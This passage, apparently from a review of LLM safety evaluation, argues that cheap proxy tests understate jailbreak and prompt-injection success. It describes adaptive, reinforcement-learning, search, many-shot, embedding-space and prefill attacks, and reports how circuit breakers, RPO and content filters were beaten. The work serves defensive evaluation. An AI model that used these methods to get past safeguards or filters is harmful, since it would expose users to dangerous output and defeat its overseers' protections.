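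Changing the attack method also changes how fast ASR rises with the number of tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries to reach an ASR of 74% with random variations alone. They needed 274 when they combined the variations with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

The gap can be much wider when a defence stops one kind of attack better than another. With SAGE protecting Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR after 100 tries was 3% for spelling changes and 67% for the coding disguise. A tester who extrapolated from the spelling-change curve would have had no reason to expect the higher figure.

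## Cases where cheap tests give the wrong answer

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, after tests with stored attack prompts or with general-purpose searches on a small budget.

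### Attackers who know the defence

Two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO (a protective text that developers add to every prompt), aim to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page make a model act against its user's wishes. Most of their evidence therefore concerns this related problem, but the original tests of both kinds of defence had the same weakness.

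Each defence was tested with the attacks that seemed most likely to work against it. In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training receives the method section of the paper that describes the defence. It writes a candidate, receives the response and a score, and tries again, while training updates its weights. Each session has five rounds and each request gets 32 sessions, which makes 160 target calls per request if 32 is the total rather than the number per training step. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier candidates, using up to 800 target calls, but success usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

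The six-attack ensemble made 727 tries per request, so the adaptive attacks didn't do better simply by making more tries, although counting calls to the target model leaves out the compute used to train the attacker. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers and on 98% against RPO. GCG, which isn't designed for any particular defence, reached 96% against RPO, so a thorough run of a standard attack would have been enough to expose RPO's weakness.

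A curve fitted to a short attack run against Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, would have predicted almost no success. The attacker model got uniformly low scores early in training, then found a few partial successes and improved very quickly.

As a group, people did better still in a competition that had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with one run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

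Nasr and colleagues also ran a quick test, using a single fixed attack template, on many of the same systems. The table compares its results with those of the search attack against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
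| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The template ranks combinations of defence and model fairly well, but it is useless for estimating risk. Over all 32 combinations, its Spearman correlation with the search attack is 0.75. But it gave 12 of them a score of exactly zero, and the search attack succeeded against those between 47% and 89% of the time. The template's results also give no basis for choosing between MELON and PIGuard.

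Defenders of proxy tests can fairly reply that the tests are meant only for ranking, and that a half-hour suite of standard attacks has the same problem. GCG, PAIR and the other attacks adapt to a model's responses, but nobody redesigns them for each new defence. Replacing a one-second test with the full ensemble would catch the error on a defence like RPO, but might well miss an error on a defence that needs a custom attack.

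Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of compute and don't try to measure how hard each defence is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way cryptography is if a GPU cluster can overcome it in a day. This standard is much stricter than the work factor that Ehghaghi and colleagues propose, under which a defence succeeds if it makes an attack take a lot of work.

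### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or too distorted to guide an attack. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. With methods that worked around the bad gradients, Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven completely and the other partially.

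Giving an attack more compute doesn't help if the extra steps go in a useless direction. Athalye and colleagues suggested some checks that take little compute. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. A black-box attack also shouldn't beat a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Other researchers began to treat passing these checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing isn't proof, because the checks miss some cases, as Athalye and colleagues had warned they might.

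The black-box check is of little use for language models. PAIR, a black-box attack, did at least as well as GCG on all nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested fully, including those with no special defence. The likelier explanation is that ten steps of GCG are a poor search, not that all nine models have masked gradients.

The next improvement for images was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 models from papers on defences. They measured accuracy under attack, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly. It was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of the models, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the other model, the difference was 0.03 points.

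AutoAttack used about as much compute as the original evaluations did on average, so the gain came from better and more varied attacks. The standard attack tends to level off after a few steps, so its number of steps is a poor measure of its strength. Variety matters because any one attack can fail completely. On one model, one of AutoAttack's four attacks left the accuracy unchanged at 79%, while another cut it to 20%.

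This is encouraging for cheap tests, but nothing as dependable exists yet for text. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and say that their own automated attacks are less reliable than the standard ones for images. Croce and Hein also recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test that defences should pass.

### Training on the test

A developer can also make a proxy misleading by training a model against it, even unintentionally. Continuous adversarial training, which uses embedding-space attacks, is popular because it takes much less compute than training against GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) found that the resistance it produces can carry over to attacks made of real text. *MixAT* (2025) tested how far it carries over on Llama 3 8B. The rates it reports are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the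 test used 40 requests.

| Attack | Original model | After embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 25% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5% |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 45% | 30% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% |
| At least one attack | 90% | 82.5% |

After the training, the share of requests that at least one attack could jailbreak fell by only 7.5 percentage points, or three requests, even though direct prompting makes it look as if the training solved the problem. The training helped a lot against GCG, as Xhonneux and Günnemann's finding would suggest, and somewhat against persuasive rewriting, but not against TAP or PAIR.

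A possible explanation, from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026), is that adversarial training protects a model against requests similar to those in the training data, but not always against ordinary rewordings, such as a translation or a change to the past tense. If so, sending more requests in the usual style won't reveal the weakness. Varying the style might, and would still take little compute.

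Sample size also matters somewhat. On Zephyr 7B, another open model, embedding-space training and MixAT's own method, which combines that training with reworded requests, both reduced direct ASR to 0%. But at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests after embedding-space training, compared with 15% after MixAT's method. Zero successes in 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so a larger direct test might have separated the two models, though it couldn't have shown how much they differed under the full set of attacks.

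Slow tests can mislead in the same way. R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B trained against GCG, which took more than 100 GPU-hours. In MixAT's tests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but persuasive rewriting worked on 65% of requests and at least one attack worked on 77.5%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al.) points out that R2D2 also resists other attacks that aim for the same affirmative openings as GCG. Attacks that share a target string are therefore less independent than they look.

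With circuit breakers, by contrast, the proxy test was wrong because of how it was set up. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defence and tested it with an embedding-space attack, which succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a protected Mistral 7B and 9.6% to a protected Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed the attack's optimiser and starting point, which required no extra compute, and reached 57.2% and 51.7%. When they then judged up to 20 responses per request during the search, instead of one at the end, both rates rose to 100%.

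About half of the error therefore came from poor settings. The rest came from using too few responses, and more compute fixed that part. Schwinn and Geisler had become suspicious through the same reasoning that underlies Athalye and colleagues' check on unlimited changes. Nothing restricted the attack's vectors, so a success rate far below 100% more likely meant that the attack had failed than that the defence had worked.

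Proxies can still be used to screen models. Hu and colleagues used them to choose which of their trained models deserved a full evaluation, then attacked those with GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and others. When proxies are used this way, a misleadingly good score wastes some GPU time on a weak model but doesn't lead to a false claim about it. A bad score on direct prompting is solid evidence that a model is weak, if the judge is right, since any user could have sent the same request. A bad score on an embedding-space attack is weaker grounds for discarding a model, because no user can type the attack.

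### Filters and reasoning

Many companies run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one filter. Testing a model without its filters may therefore overstate how well attacks work on a real service. Using more compute would, if anything, increase this error by finding more jailbreaks that the filters would have stopped.

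In Nasr and colleagues' prompt-injection tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack got past three of the four filters at least 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

A tester can send direct requests through the whole service, filters included, in little extra time. Prefilling and embedding-space attacks are harder to test this way, because many services don't let users prefill a response, and an embedding-space attack produces vectors instead of text that an input filter could read. For an open model, testing without filters is the right choice anyway, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

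Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cause a different problem. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a study for the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of prefill with five versions of each. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

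On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at least one of the openings worked on 25% of requests when placed at the start of the reasoning, and on at least 99% when placed in the final answer. A tester who tried the openings only at the start of the reasoning would have called the model fairly robust. With several other reasoning models, the harmful content appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successes, but a judge that read only the final answer would have recorded a refusal.

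The wording mattered nearly as much as the position. On average across six recent large models, a generic offer to help worked on 19.6% of requests, an opening that named the request, as AdvBench's do, worked on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening worked on 73.7%. Developers may have trained their models to refuse after the best-known openings, which would be another case of training on the test, but the study doesn't establish this.

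An obvious remedy is to try all 115 openings. At one second per response, this would take about two minutes per request, still 15 times faster than the ensemble, though long reasoning and larger models would take longer. It would still miss some jailbreaks. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general-purpose kind of opening succeeded on about 32% of requests, while one that someone wrote to imitate the model's reasoning, after reading its responses, succeeded on 55%.

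### Noise from requests, settings and judges

Even a well-chosen test can rank two models in the wrong order by chance. Beyer and colleagues give an example with 150 requests and 75 successes, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many requests.

Settings can cause larger errors, which extra requests don't reduce because they all use the same settings. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and rule for excluding special tokens. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, lowered the ASR to 47%.

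Another common choice is to always take the model's most likely next token, which can miss harmful responses that would appear in normal use. More compute does help here, because testers can sample several responses.

A test can also give the wrong answer when its judge is biased. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses and found that their attack success rates (ASR) differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models. The gap varied widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that a common way of judging with GPT-4 overestimates ASR by an average of 27%.

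Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the most extreme example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated requests into languages with little training data and measured an average ASR of 96.0% when they checked responses for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using detailed instructions. Presumably the phrase check missed refusals in other languages and counted gibberish as compliance. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two of their attacks.

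*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they use different definitions of a jailbreak. Some of the disagreement between judges comes from this difference. In those cases neither judge is necessarily wrong, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

The mix of requests also affects the result, especially for direct prompting. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of direct requests about violent crime and 20.3% of those about sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates for all types of hazard were between 14.8% and 22.7%. A direct test would therefore greatly understate how often models respond unsafely about violent crime when attacked, and its overall rate would depend heavily on the share of requests about sexual content.

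Beyer and colleagues also point out that small datasets make research faster, let academics with few GPUs take part, and are good enough when the effect is large. Earlier work on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, found that 100 carefully chosen questions could stand in for more than 15,000. Slow tests are noisy too, because they use the same requests and judges, and their long run times are a common reason for testing on fewer requests. To check the judges, Beyer and colleagues recommend that a person review about 100 responses whenever someone introduces a new attack or defence, which takes an afternoon or so and no GPU time.
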